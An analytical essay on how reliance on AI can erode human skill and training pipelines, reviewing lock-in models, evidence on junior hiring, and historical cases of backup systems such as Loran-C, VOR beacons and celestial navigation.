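Conformity delays both the adoption of AI and the return to human work, while skill loss delays only the return. Suppose, as in the simplest model, that everybody has the average skill and that skill fades to a minimum of 0.5. Without conformity, people adopt AI when bₐ rises above 1 and return when it falls below 0.5. With conformity at κ = 0.2, they adopt at 1.2 and return at 0.3. A profession with strong traditions might therefore adopt AI later than other professions and then find it harder to give up.

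The two causes of lock-in also need different solutions. Suppose all designers use AI, bₐ is 0.9 and conformity is the only obstacle. A designer who stops alone will soon start again, but if more than a quarter stop together, the rest will follow. They would earn 1 instead of 0.9 from the first day, and none would want to restart. They may only need to find out that the others want to stop too, as the students in Andreoni and colleagues' experiment did from the poll.

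If skill has also fallen to 0.5, the same agreement would cut everyone's earnings from 0.9 to 0.5 on the first day. Even after everyone else had stopped, each designer would be tempted to return to AI until their skill reached 0.7, which is AI's value of 0.9 minus the penalty for differing from the others. If practice halves the gap to full skill every six months, reaching 0.7 takes about four and a half months, and earning more than they did with AI takes about 14 months. An agreement is enough to end AI use when only conformity sustains it, but after skill loss the designers also have to relearn, and someone has to pay for that.

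### Getting stuck without anyone else's help

A person can also become locked into delegating to AI without copying anyone else. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a learner who does a long series of similar tasks and delegates more of them whenever AI outperforms the learner.

If a teacher fixed the share of tasks a learner delegates at p, the learner's skill would settle at (1−p)/(1−p+Δp), where Δ measures how strongly delegation erodes skill. With p at one half and Δ at 2, skill would settle at a third of its maximum, whether the learner began as a novice or an expert. But if the learner adjusts p in response to results, they end up either fully skilled and delegating nothing, or with no skill left and delegating everything, depending on their initial skill and habits. Better AI makes the second outcome more likely, because the learner has to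 practise for longer before outperforming it. Huang and Vishnoi also prove that AI can improve the learner's results at first but make them worse in the long run than if the learner had never used it.

Krakauer's model adds a distinction between tools that people can learn from and tools that they can't. It follows a user's competence and reliance as a tool's availability rises from 0 to 1. A well-trained user stays competent until availability passes about 0.87, while someone who never learned the task becomes dependent at about 0.38. Two pupils with the same calculator can therefore end up with very different abilities if only one learned arithmetic first. This result agrees with the evidence on AI so far, which is stronger for failure to learn than for skill loss in experts.

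Krakauer calls a tool transparent if users can mentally reconstruct how it works. A map or an abacus is highly transparent, whereas satellite navigation doesn't show how it chose the route. Language models could be either. A user can learn the method by reconstructing and checking an answer, but not by simply accepting it. In the model, if transparency falls below the level of skill at which people are tempted to delegate, even experts become dependent.

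That conclusion follows almost directly from Krakauer's assumption that a tool's transparency sets a ceiling on its user's skill. The model lowers anyone who starts above the ceiling to that level, and it sets the ceiling for satellite navigation at 0.25. A London taxi driver who has learned the whole city and then buys a satnav would start with a skill of 0.25, and driving without the satnav could never raise it further. Real drivers can learn streets by driving them. The model gives a reason to teach skills before introducing tools, but it isn't evidence that opaque tools make experts lose their skill.

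Krakauer also describes lock-in for whole populations, but with a different cause. In this model, people weigh the effort of learning a skill against the risk that the tool will fail. That risk falls from 60% when nobody relies on the tool to zero when everybody does. Like a telephone network, the tool gets better as more people join, which would produce lock-in even if nobody forgot anything.

### AI use as a contagion

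*Large-Language Models as a Cognitive Virus* (Solé and colleagues, 2026) compares the spread of language models to an epidemic. In its model, people move between not using AI, using it and depending on it persistently. Social transmission, recovery and collective reinforcement together can produce a tipping point, after which a small increase in adoption leads to a rapid shift towards dependence. This is probably closer to social tipping than the models in which people copy success. The proposed remedy, "cognitive immunization", is to reduce transmission and make it easier to stop using AI. The comparison fits less well where people adopt AI because it helps them, since people don't choose to catch a disease for its benefits.

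Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, include social pressure explicitly. Their model follows human skill, H, and the share of tasks that people delegate, D:

- Change in skill = α(H+ε)(1−H)(1−D) − βHD
- Change in delegation = γ(K−H)D(1−D) + δD²(1−D)

Practice builds skill at a rate set by α, and delegation erodes it at a rate set by β. The small number ε lets people with no skill start to relearn. People delegate more when AI's capability, K, exceeds their skill, and γ sets how strongly they respond to the difference. The last term is social pressure, with strength δ. It only pushes people towards AI, even when hardly anyone uses it, so it can't represent a profession whose members look down on AI.

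In simulations of 100 people, Park and colleagues found that skill stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80. Skill fell to 0.59 when K was 0.85 and to 0.16 when K was 0.90. They place a "critical threshold" at about 0.85 and warn that AI crossed it in 2023.

Social pressure barely affects this threshold. When Park and colleagues varied δ from zero to four times its usual value, the threshold stayed between 0.845 and 0.895. Their simulated people started with an average skill of 0.8, so a K of 0.85 is roughly where AI becomes clearly better than the people using it. In the equations without random noise, the state in which people are fully skilled and don't delegate remains stable until K reaches 1. The figure of 0.85 therefore probably depends a good deal on the simulation's starting conditions.

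### Does the data support a threshold of 0.85?

Park and colleagues used four studies of deskilling to estimate how fast skill fades. For pilots, they treated a finding that 38% failed basic simulator tasks as a 38% decline in skill over 20 years of using autopilots. They justified this by assuming that nearly all the pilots would once have passed.

Even if that is true, a failure rate doesn't measure lost skill. Suppose pilots once averaged 80 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 4 and a pass mark of 70. Fewer than 1% would have failed. If the average fell to 71, about 40% would fail, although the pilots would have lost only 11% of their skill. The rate of decline would then be about a quarter of the rate Park and colleagues calculated. The 38% also matches six of the 16 pilots in the Boeing 747 tests by Casner and colleagues. Casner and colleagues had no record of how well those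 pilots used to perform.

The other estimates have similar problems. In a follow-up of 13 drivers, GPS use had a correlation of −0.68 with the change in maze scores. Park and colleagues turn this into a 30% loss of navigation skill, but a correlation measures how closely two things vary together, not how far either has fallen. They also count Turkish students' failure to learn maths with a chatbot as forgetting. The model has one adjustable rate for each study's single result, so it was bound to fit all four, as Park and colleagues acknowledge.

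For a stronger test, they fitted the model to 102 mathematics results from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, covering 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. They used each country's internet adoption as the measure of delegation. The model accounted for 94.6% of the variation with only three parameters.

That number is less impressive than it looks. Internet adoption includes pupils watching maths lessons online, and it rose almost everywhere while schools were changing in many other ways. The average score across OECD countries fell by 28 points, but 17 of those came between 2018 and 2022, when the pandemic closed schools. Each country's curve also needs a starting point, and if Park and colleagues took it from the country's first score, much of the fit reflects differences between countries that already existed. They prefer their model to two alternatives because it has the lowest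 score, 521, on a measure that penalises extra parameters. Counting 15 starting points as parameters would raise this to about 590, worse than the alternatives' 541 and 547. Even a perfect fit would show only that the model can describe a gradual decline, because no country in the data has collapsed suddenly.

To compare AI with the threshold, Park and colleagues divided AI scores on four tests by the scores of human experts. GPT-3.5 averaged 0.57 and GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, averaged 0.86. Adjusting for a disputed bar exam result lowers GPT-4's average to 0.83, back below the threshold. More importantly, the scales don't match, since an expert scores 1 on these tests but the people in the simulations start at 0.8. Good exam answers also don't show that AI can take over a job, or that people will let it. Current AI is far stronger than GPT-4, so a better mapping might well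 put it above any sensible threshold, but this mapping can't show when AI crossed it. Park and colleagues reasonably describe the threshold itself as a hypothesis. The time steps in their simulations also have no fixed length, so the model gives no date by which a collapse should have happened.

### What might make it easier to go back

In Lambiotte's model, faster relearning is the most direct way to help a population return to working without AI. A hospital could also pay radiologists a normal salary while they retrain and are still slow. The model represents this only indirectly, but a holdout who earns as much as everyone else has less reason to start delegating to AI.

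The models disagree about tools that preserve practice, for example by asking users to attempt an answer first. In Lambiotte's model, when skill erodes more slowly, a discount has to last longer to lock people in, but return is no easier once all skill has gone. In the model by Frigerio and colleagues, a tool can raise the floor η, so that its users always keep some skill. A high enough floor removes bistability. With the values used above, it has to be at least about 0.73 in the simple version and about 0.47 when ρ is 1. A tool that only slows forgetting is therefore much less valuable than one that stops it at a useful level.

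Another option is to require people to do some tasks without AI. Park and colleagues tested this with K at 0.9, in simulations where AI was also unavailable at random 5% of the time:

| Share of tasks done without AI | Average skill at the end |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.22 |
| 20% | 0.31 |
| 30% | 0.42 |
| 40% | 0.53 |

Park and colleagues emphasise that the 20% rule preserves 92% more skill than no rule. That is correct, but people who started at 0.8 still lose more than half of their skill. They also write that the rule preserves "the majority of human capability", which is inconsistent with their own figures. The other models also give low values. Huang and Vishnoi's formula gives a skill of 0.11 for someone who does a fifth of tasks alone, if Δ is 2. In the model by Frigerio and colleagues, the same habit would raise the floor from 0 to only 0.2.

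All these figures depend on how much skill a given amount of practice maintains, which the equations were not designed to determine. Real skills may need less practice, since the Boeing 747 pilots still steered well with hardly any, although they navigated badly. A 20% rule might be generous for some skills and useless for others, so an employer should test unaided performance before choosing a percentage.

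### Assumptions that carry the result

Whether recovery takes months or generations depends mainly on how the models treat relearning. Frigerio and colleagues assume that people improve fastest when they have most to regain, as does Lambiotte. Park and colleagues instead assume that learning is slowest when skill is close to zero, because new skill builds on old. They conclude that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover, and estimate that going from no skill to half takes about 2,000 steps. But solving their equation with their own values and no AI gives about 92 steps, since learning speeds up as skill returns. Losing half of one's skill through complete delegation takes about 23 steps, so recovery in their model is about four times slower than loss. That is a serious problem for a hospital, but it does not support their estimate of centuries.

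The models also mostly assume that the user's skill doesn't affect the quality of AI-assisted work. But a skilled radiologist can catch some of the software's mistakes that an unskilled one would miss. When Lambiotte let skill improve AI-assisted work, the range of AI values with two stable outcomes shrank from 0.24 to 0.14, and then to 0.05 as skill mattered more. Lock-in is therefore most plausible for tasks where people add little to what AI produces.

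If using AI builds skill, as it seems to have done for the customer-service agents, it can make workers less dependent on the tool, and a company might find it easier to stop using the tool than before. The models can't show which tasks have this effect.

The imitators in these populations are also shortsighted. A designer who sees an unaided expert earning 1 may copy the expert's way of working, earn 0.1 and go back to AI, without considering what a year of practice would bring. Real people can plan, and organisations can borrow to pay for retraining. They are more likely to do so if they expect AI to remain worse than a skilled person, but staying with AI may be sensible if they expect it to keep improving. Most of these models hold the quality of AI fixed.

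Finally, the simulated people in the models by Frigerio and colleagues and by Lambiotte never retire. Anyone in these models who loses a skill has had the chance to practise it and can regain it by practising again. A real profession replaces its members every few decades, and the new members need someone to teach them.

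## How organisations stop producing skilled people

A profession can lose a skill even if none of its members forget it. Experts retire, so the skill survives only if beginners keep joining and get enough practice to replace them. AI threatens the supply of replacements because much of the routine work it takes over is work that beginners used to learn from.

### Five years without hiring

Imagine a hospital group with 100 radiologists, who each work for 30 years and take ten years to become experts. With steady hiring, about 3.3 people join and 3.3 retire each year, so the group always has about 67 experts and 33 learners. Then it buys an AI system, stops hiring for five years, and afterwards goes back to hiring at the old rate:

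| Year | Staff | Learners | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 33 | 67 |
| 5 | 83 | 17 | 67 |
| 10 | 83 | 17 | 67 |
| 15 | 83 | 33 | 50 |
| 30 | 83 | 33 | 50 |
| 35 | 100 | 33 | 67 |

The number of experts doesn't change for ten years, because the existing learners become experts as fast as older colleagues retire. In year 5 the group is saving 17 salaries, and experts make up 80% of its staff instead of 67%, so it looks more experienced than before. The shortage starts after year 10, when the people it didn't hire would have started to become experts. It ends in year 35, when the last of them would have retired.

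The group can end the shortage sooner by hiring at double the usual rate for five years. It has 67 experts again in year 20 if it starts as soon as the freeze ends, or in year 25 if it waits until experts start to run short in year 10. It could also hire experts from other hospitals, but that won't work if those hospitals bought the same software at about the same time and stopped hiring too. If the group never hires again, its last expert retires in year 30.

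Fifty experts may be enough if AI does a quarter of the expert work. The group would notice a shortage only when it had to work without AI.

### Trainees who get too little practice

The group would lose just as many experts if it kept hiring but the people it hired in those five years never got enough practice. Its staff would stay at 100, so nobody could spot the problem from the personnel records.

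*Shadow Learning* (Matthew Beane, 2019) describes how surgical robots reduced trainees' practice in American teaching hospitals. In open surgery, the surgeon needs an assistant, so trainees take part and do more as they improve. With a surgical robot, the surgeon can control all the instruments from a console, so handing over to a slower trainee becomes optional. Trainees spent much of their time watching, and many qualified to use the robot with little practice.

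A minority of trainees did become skilled, mostly by bending the rules. They specialised in robotic surgery earlier than they were supposed to, spent long hours practising on simulators and watching recordings of operations, and looked for chances to operate with little supervision. This improved their robotic skills, but it took time from the rest of their training and could put patients at risk.

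Beane studied remote-controlled surgical robots that didn't use AI to make decisions. His fieldwork is still relevant to AI because trainees lost practice when the expert stopped needing their help, and a lawyer who gets first drafts from AI may not need a junior's help either. But we can't infer from it how many surgeons were less capable as a result.

### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

The best evidence on hiring comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) updates a study the three first published in August 2025. (Brynjolfsson also worked on the customer-service study.) They followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of American firms, and ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with.

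Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, this gap was 15%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment at the firms studied grew by 6%.

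Firms opened this gap by hiring fewer young people. Young workers in exposed jobs did not leave or lose their jobs more often than before. The falls were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and did not appear in those where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

A 19% gap is much less drastic than a hiring freeze. If the hospital group permanently hired 19% fewer people, its number of experts would fall from 67 to 54 between years 10 and 30.

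Other figures also suggest that office careers have become harder to enter. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group. The report estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its growth from 2005 to 2019 would predict, mainly because employers didn't hire people in the first place. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while in the economy as a whole it hardly changed.

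The estimated number of missing jobs depends heavily on the growth trend used. Levanon's *Three Million Missing Jobs* extends the 1.9% annual growth of 2015 to 2019 and gets a shortfall of about 3 million, though it seems to cover a somewhat larger group of jobs. Neither number is a count of trainees.

Initial employment has also fallen among new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI, by 5 percentage points according to *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper. The paper reports that their earnings fell by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying industries. Graduates who take jobs in a different industry may still have good careers, but they won't become the experts that their original profession needs.

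### Did AI cause the fall?

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen present results that make some explanations of the gap other than AI less likely, though they don't claim that AI caused it. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms or computer occupations, and when they adjust for remote work and for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates. It also kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

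Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. In the main regression, employment of young people in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of workers with degrees cuts this to 9 points. In a second sample of firms, the same adjustment cuts the fall from 19 points to 6, and the remaining 6 could be due to chance. The pandemic may have left graduates less well prepared, in which case the smaller figures are closer to AI's effect. But AI may be especially good at what people learn in college, and then the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

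The pandemic also distorted the starting point. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the others by mid-2020, then lost about 30, so nearly half of the later decline reversed the earlier gain. The pattern is much weaker in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13.2 points in the payroll sample but 2.2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, with an uncertainty interval that includes zero.

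Other researchers are also divided over how much AI has reduced junior hiring. Lambert and Schindler, cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link between the two. Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, thinks new evidence on graduates' subjects strengthens the case that AI matters, but that the end of the technology industry's hiring boom still explains some of the fall. According to Catrinescu (2026), in *The Capability Transfer*, the OECD has concluded that the role of language models in young people's difficulties "appears to be limited".

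AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people in some occupations, but nobody knows by how much. A young person whom a firm doesn't hire, whether because of AI or interest rates, won't be there ten years later to replace someone who retires. But if interest rates are to blame, hiring should recover with the economy.

Some employers now plan to hire more junior staff. Catrinescu reports that IBM announced it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026, partly to secure future senior staff. American employers surveyed in the autumn planned to hire 2.4% fewer graduates from the class of 2026, but by spring they planned to hire 5.6% more.

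### Why firms train too few people

A firm that trains someone may not get its money back. Suppose that for three years a trainee costs the firm £20,000 a year more than they produce, and afterwards is worth an extra £15,000 a year to any employer. A rival that trains nobody can offer the worker most of that £15,000 in higher pay. The firm has to match the offer or lose the worker, and either way it doesn't recover its £60,000, even though the worker's extra value would cover that cost in four years.

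Economists have long known that firms may train too few people because trained workers can leave for another employer. Apprenticeships partly solve this problem because trainees accept low pay and do useful routine work while they learn. If AI can do that work for almost nothing, the net cost of training each person rises. Firms still pay for some training because changing jobs is difficult, which lets them keep part of the benefit. Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke developed this explanation in the 1990s.

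A firm can also put off the problem by relying on experts it already has. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* argues that today's experts use AI well because they spent years developing judgement through the kind of work that AI now lets others avoid.

Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, show how a manager can run down the skill of existing staff without making any miscalculation. In their model, a worker with skill S who uses AI for a share u of their work produces

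(1−u)S + (α + βS − γu)u

Here α is the part of AI's contribution that doesn't depend on the user's skill, β measures how much the contribution does depend on it, and γ accounts for people delegating the easiest tasks first. If full skill is 1 and a worker uses AI for a share u of their work, their skill gradually moves towards 1−u, so someone who uses AI for half of their work ends up with half of their potential skill.

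The results below are for α, β and γ equal to 1, with skill closing 30% of the remaining gap each year. The worker plans over roughly a ten-year career and the manager over a three-year stay in the job.

| | Worker chooses | Manager chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work using AI | 12.5% | 26% |
| Output just after adoption | +11% | +19% |
| Skill in the long run | −12.5% | −26% |
| Output in the long run | −2% | −7% |
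| Output falls below its original level after | 7 years | 4.5 years |

Both choices are rational given these horizons, because the gains come before the losses. But the manager has usually left by the time output falls below where it started, while the worker is still there with less skill. Caosun and Aral call a deployment an *augmentation trap* if it leaves the worker worse off over their whole career than if AI had never arrived. The manager's choice just meets this definition, since the worker's total output is about 0.3% lower than without AI when later years count for less.

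The trap in this model is therefore quite shallow, and better AI could remove it. If α were above 1.25, the worker's own choice would also raise long-run output. Like most of the earlier models, this one holds the quality of AI fixed.

When the tool helps beginners most, workers in this model can end up either fully skilled or entirely dependent on AI, much like the learners in Huang and Vishnoi's model. If the manager has a shorter horizon, workers need more skill at the start to avoid becoming dependent.

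### Juniors who never become seniors

Catrinescu extends this model from one worker to a firm that has to replace its seniors. Juniors do *codified* work, which people can learn from written procedures. Seniors do work that needs *tacit* knowledge, which people can use but not fully put into words. In the model, a new recruit takes about ten years to become a senior, 5% of seniors retire each year, and juniors learn senior work only through unaided practice on tasks that AI doesn't cover.

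In the main scenario, the number of juniors falls to 19% below its 2022 level in 2027 and then partly recovers, as AI lets juniors take over more of the seniors' work. By 2035 juniors make up 66% of staff, up from 58% in 2022, but the firm is turning them into seniors at only 36% of the old rate. From 2032 it has fewer seniors than it needs, and the loss of output reaches 1.5% in 2035 and 9% in 2050. A recovery in entry-level hiring would therefore not prove that training had recovered.

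Catrinescu emphasises that AI leaves juniors with less and less uncovered work to practise on. But in the main scenario, almost all of the fall in the rate at which the firm produces seniors comes from how much juniors use AI. If they worked unaided, the rate would be 98% of its old level. Giving juniors a fifth of the uncovered work to do unaided raises the rate in 2035 from 36% to 59% of its old level, but reduces output by about 4% each year because they do the work less well. A manager with a three-year horizon has little reason to accept this loss.

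The dates depend on Catrinescu's assumptions about the share of work that was codified in 2022, the skill of new recruits and the speed at which AI learns tacit work, so they should not be read as forecasts. No published data measure how fast AI learns tacit work. The loss in 2050 ranges from 1.5% to 26% across the scenarios. The model also implies that firms already need at least 17% fewer seniors than in 2022, but payroll data show that employment of experienced workers in the same occupations is flat or rising. The model assumes that seniors' skill stays constant, although Caosun and Aral cite a year-long study in which cancer specialists' judgement gradually worsened as they used AI.

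### When everyone stops adding to shared knowledge

People who learn something for themselves often teach others as a side effect. A programmer who tracks down and fixes a rare bug in their own system may post the solution where thousands of people can find it. Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar modelled what happens when AI makes this effort unnecessary, and MIT has summarised their model.

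In the model, a good decision needs both general knowledge and knowledge of one's own situation. Investors, for example, need to know how bonds work and how much money they can afford to lose. People usually learn both together. If AI gives accurate personal advice, they have less reason to learn, and each person ignores the small contribution their learning would have made to everyone else's general knowledge.

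General knowledge goes out of date, so people have to keep learning to maintain it. They learn enough to do so only while the community's knowledge stays above a critical level, because learning is less rewarding when there is less knowledge. Below that level, people learn less, knowledge shrinks, and learning becomes even less rewarding. A community can cross this tipping point even if nobody copies anyone else's use of AI.

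Moderately accurate AI makes people better off in this model, while very accurate AI can make them worse off. The researchers propose a temporary ban on agentic AI until knowledge has recovered, followed by a permanent limit on its accuracy. The limit would be hard to defend to a patient who got a worse diagnosis because of it. Improving how people share knowledge, such as through public forums and professional networks, also lowers the risk of collapse and makes people better off whatever the quality of AI.

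The decline in questions on the programming forum Stack Overflow fits the first part of the story. Catrinescu reports that programmers posted more than 200,000 new questions a month at the peak in 2014, 3,862 in December 2025 and about 1,400 in July 2026. The decline began before language models, though it sped up after ChatGPT's release. Programmers now ask each other far fewer questions in public, but they may still be learning elsewhere. The model's conclusion also weakens if AI adds enough to general knowledge. According to MIT's summary, this contribution would have to be very large to stop the erosion, and its size will depend on how good AI becomes at making discoveries.

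### What organisations have forgotten before

Organisations lost skills long before AI, and economists have measured how fast. In *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), Lanier Benkard studied the labour Lockheed needed to build each L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner of the 1970s and early 1980s. Aircraft factories normally need fewer hours per plane as they build more, but when demand slumped and production slowed, Lockheed's hours per plane rose again.

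Benkard estimated that Lockheed lost about 4% of its accumulated experience each month, or 39% a year. If each doubling of experience cuts the hours needed to build a plane by 20%, losing 39% raises them by about 17%. Lockheed still had its drawings and its factory, but layoffs and staff turnover had broken up teams that knew how to do the work quickly. The company could rebuild that experience only by building more planes at a higher cost.

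*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), by Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, is about a skill that took longer to acquire. The weapons designers they interviewed relied on judgement they had developed by working with experienced colleagues and seeing how their designs performed in tests. Designers need this judgement to decide, for example, how far to trust a computer simulation. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if a whole generation stopped designing weapons, its successors would have to reinvent part of the skill, even if they had all the documents.

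They supported this with the history of countries that had a head start. Spies gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and Britain had scientists who had helped to build it. The Soviet Union still took four years after the war to test its own version, and Britain took nearly six from its decision to build one. The American laboratory at Los Alamos had taken little more than two. Part of the delay had nothing to do with tacit knowledge, because both countries also had to produce plutonium and had less money, but good documents clearly didn't make the work quick.

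The two cases suggest that a profession that stops training people can face different consequences. Lockheed's workers became slower but could still build the plane. A profession that loses its last experienced members may have to repeat years of trial and error, and in medicine some of the errors would harm patients.

### Can AI record expertise and teach it?

Lockheed's engineers couldn't learn from a drawing why a part was made a certain way. An AI system trained on an organisation's drafts, corrections and discussions could explain such choices, even after the experts retired. If this works well enough, organisations might need fewer experts to train the next generation.

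There is some evidence that people can learn skills from AI. The customer-service agents who still worked faster when their AI went down had probably learned from it, including things that the company's best agents might have struggled to describe. In a field experiment that Catrinescu cites, AI improved the performance of below-average consultants by 43% and that of above-average ones by 17%. But the researchers measured this while the consultants were using the AI, so the result doesn't show what the consultants had learned.

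The skills used in customer-service chats are easy for AI to capture because the whole job is done in text and the system can compare thousands of similar conversations. A surgeon's skill is harder to capture because much of it is in their hands, and few people write down what a tissue feels like just before it tears. An organisation's own history is also hard to capture. Catrinescu's example is the reasons for a decision taken in 2019, which no outside supplier can learn from other firms. A company could record such things by having AI question its senior staff or keep their corrections, but nobody has measured how much of their knowledge this preserves.

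Using payroll data, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of young people grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, while employment of experienced workers grew faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. These patterns are consistent with AI having mostly learned codified knowledge. However, the pattern for young people is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for education, and neither pattern shows what AI will be able to learn later.

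Experts also need to recognise when they don't know something, and AI advice may make that harder to learn. Catrinescu describes experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) in which the share of people declining to answer a question fell from 35% to 1% when AI advice appeared automatically. The researchers chose questions on which the advice was nearly always wrong, so people may behave more sensibly with a good AI teacher.

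The teaching experiments so far have lasted between a few minutes and a few months, while the hospital group's radiologists need ten years to become experts. A fair test would train some radiologists mainly with AI and others mainly with senior colleagues, then compare how well both groups read difficult scans unaided. Even if the AI-trained radiologists did just as well, the hospital group would have to make sure it could still use the AI teacher after dropping the AI that reads the scans, because it could lose both at once if they came from the same supplier.

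## Backup systems that were scrapped, kept or rebuilt

A hospital could keep all its experts and still be unable to stop using AI. A radiologist who can read scans well without AI still needs software to display them, the patient's earlier images, enough colleagues to share the work and a hospital policy that accepts readings made without AI. If the AI supplier also stores the images, cancelling the contract may cut radiologists off from images they need. Navigation and cash are older cases in which people lost, kept or rebuilt the means to do without a newer system.

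### The American shutdown of Loran-C

Loran is a navigation system in which a receiver works out its position from radio signals sent by ground stations. Manufacturers built over 70,000 Loran receivers during the Second World War, according to Inside GNSS's *eLoran Surging as Protection for GNSS and Users* (2026). AIN (2010) reported that a later version, Loran-C, cost the United States $36 million a year, which the government considered unaffordable.

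According to the US government's archived page *LORAN-C Infrastructure & E-LORAN*, President Obama declared Loran-C obsolete in May 2009, and Congress allowed its shutdown that October on two conditions. The Coast Guard had to certify that the shutdown would not harm safety at sea, and the Department of Homeland Security had to certify that nobody needed Loran-C as a backup for GPS. Both had done so by mid-January 2010, according to Inside GNSS's *USCG Publishes Loran-C Termination; DHS Says Not Needed for GPS Backup*, and the stations began to close on 8 February. The shutdown was expected to save $190 million. An opinion article, FPRI's *Avoiding a Homeland Security Error that Could Leave the U.S. Flying Blind* (2010), called this figure dubious because it left out the cost of demolishing the stations and cleaning up the sites.

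The last Loran stations were due to stop transmitting by 1 October 2010. Two weeks later, Obama signed a law ordering a study of whether the country needed a backup for GPS. In 2014 Congress temporarily barred the Coast Guard from dismantling what was left of Loran. In 2018 Congress told the Secretary of Transportation to set up a land-based backup for GPS's timing signals, but only if Congress provided the money.

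Eight years later, advocates are still asking for a national backup. Dana Goward argues in RNTF's *GPS Backup at Home* (2026) that the Department of Defense should ensure the country gets one, because GPS signals are weak and easy to imitate. Airliners near conflict zones regularly receive fake signals, and researchers at Georgia Tech have identified 22 places worldwide where ships encounter interference. In October 2026, a senior defence official mentioned "ground-based GPS" for military bases but gave no details, so it is unclear whether civilians could use it.

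Keeping Loran would have been easier than rebuilding it. Before the shutdown, engineers had designed a more precise version, eLoran. But manufacturers didn't want to make receivers until the government committed to the system, and without receivers it was almost impossible to show that eLoran was useful. GPS, by contrast, has so many users that a receiver chip costs only a few dollars.

China, Russia, South Korea and Saudi Arabia kept their Loran systems, while the United States switched its own off before interference became a widespread problem. South Korea therefore had a working ground system when North Korea interfered with GPS. It plans three more eLoran stations because the interference continues, according to RNTF's *GPS Backup* (2026). Inside GNSS reports that Britain is leading a revival of Loran in the West.

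### The radio beacons that pilots saved

The FAA faced a similar choice over its VORs, radio beacons that let pilots find their direction from a known point on the ground. They were the main means of navigation before GPS. When the FAA proposed closing many of them in 2011, more than 95% were past their economic life, and replacing them all would have cost $1 billion, according to Flying magazine.

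The FAA initially wanted to close about 500 of nearly 1,000 VOR beacons. Private pilots objected through their association, AOPA, and the number fell to 308, according to its article *FAA begins decommissioning VORs*. The FAA adopted the final policy in 2016.

The FAA's *Backup Navigation During a GPS Disruption* (2025) explains how the smaller network is supposed to work. A pilot who loses GPS over the mainland United States should be able to pick up a beacon from 5,000 feet above the ground, then either fly from beacon to beacon or land without GPS at an airport within 100 nautical miles. To make this possible with fewer beacons, the FAA is extending the approved range of each one at that height from 40 to 70 nautical miles. This roughly triples the area each beacon covers, and pilots don't need new equipment to use the longer range.

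In July 2025 the FAA planned to keep 594 of its 896 beacons, or 66%. In April 2026 Deborah Lawrence, who manages its navigation programmes, reported in *FAA Navigation Programs Update* (2026) that the FAA had closed 215 beacons, which left 681, or 76% of the original number. It planned to stop closing beacons that July for lack of money, and so keep more than it had intended.

Most of the beacons are more than 30 years old, and the FAA has no contracts for replacing them. It is considering taking parts from some beacons to repair others. A network can therefore officially remain in service while the number of working beacons slowly falls.

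A beacon is also useless to a pilot who has no receiver or has forgotten how to use one. American airlines must equip their aircraft with a navigation system that works without GPS, but many private aircraft with an approved GPS system don't need one. The FAA advises pilots to practise beacon approaches and warns them not to load the approach into their GPS first. For airliners, it is also adding about 123 ground stations that let aircraft measure their distance from known points.

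### The Navy's return to the stars

The US Navy gave up celestial navigation, in which sailors work out a ship's position by measuring the angles of the sun and stars, after GPS made it seem unnecessary, but later brought it back. The Los Angeles Times (2015) reported that the Naval Academy taught the method until 1998 and that the Navy ended training in the fleet in 2006. The Academy's own account says it dropped the subject in 2006. The Navy resumed training ships' navigators in 2011, and the Academy resumed classes in 2015, partly because of the threat of cyberattacks.

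The first classes in celestial navigation were modest. The Naval Academy added three hours to an existing course, according to *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015). Ocean Navigator reports that the Navy's surface warfare school in Rhode Island gave officers 26 hours of classroom work and practice with a sextant, which measures the angle of the sun or a star above the horizon.

The school's navigation course has since grown from five weeks in 2025 to seven, according to the Department of War's *Graduates of Navy's Surface Navigation Course Steer Fleet*. The course covers paper charts and electronic systems as well as the stars. Crews crossing the open ocean now have to practise celestial navigation on the way. One instructor says that crews boast of travelling 3,000 miles without GPS, but the report gives no measure of their accuracy.

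The Navy could restart celestial navigation training because a ship with a sextant, an accurate clock and tables doesn't depend on anyone else's equipment. The gap was also short enough for older officers to remember what they had learned. An Academy instructor told Military Times, in *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation* (2015), that the new lieutenants were the ones who lacked the training. After a gap of 30 years, the Navy might have had to learn the skill from books.

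### How Swedish shops and customers gave up cash

The decline of cash in Sweden is the closest real case of a social tipping cascade that weakened a fallback. In 2010, about 40% of people had used cash for their most recent purchase in a shop. The share was 10% in 2023 and 5% in 2025, according to the *Payments Report 2026* from the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank.

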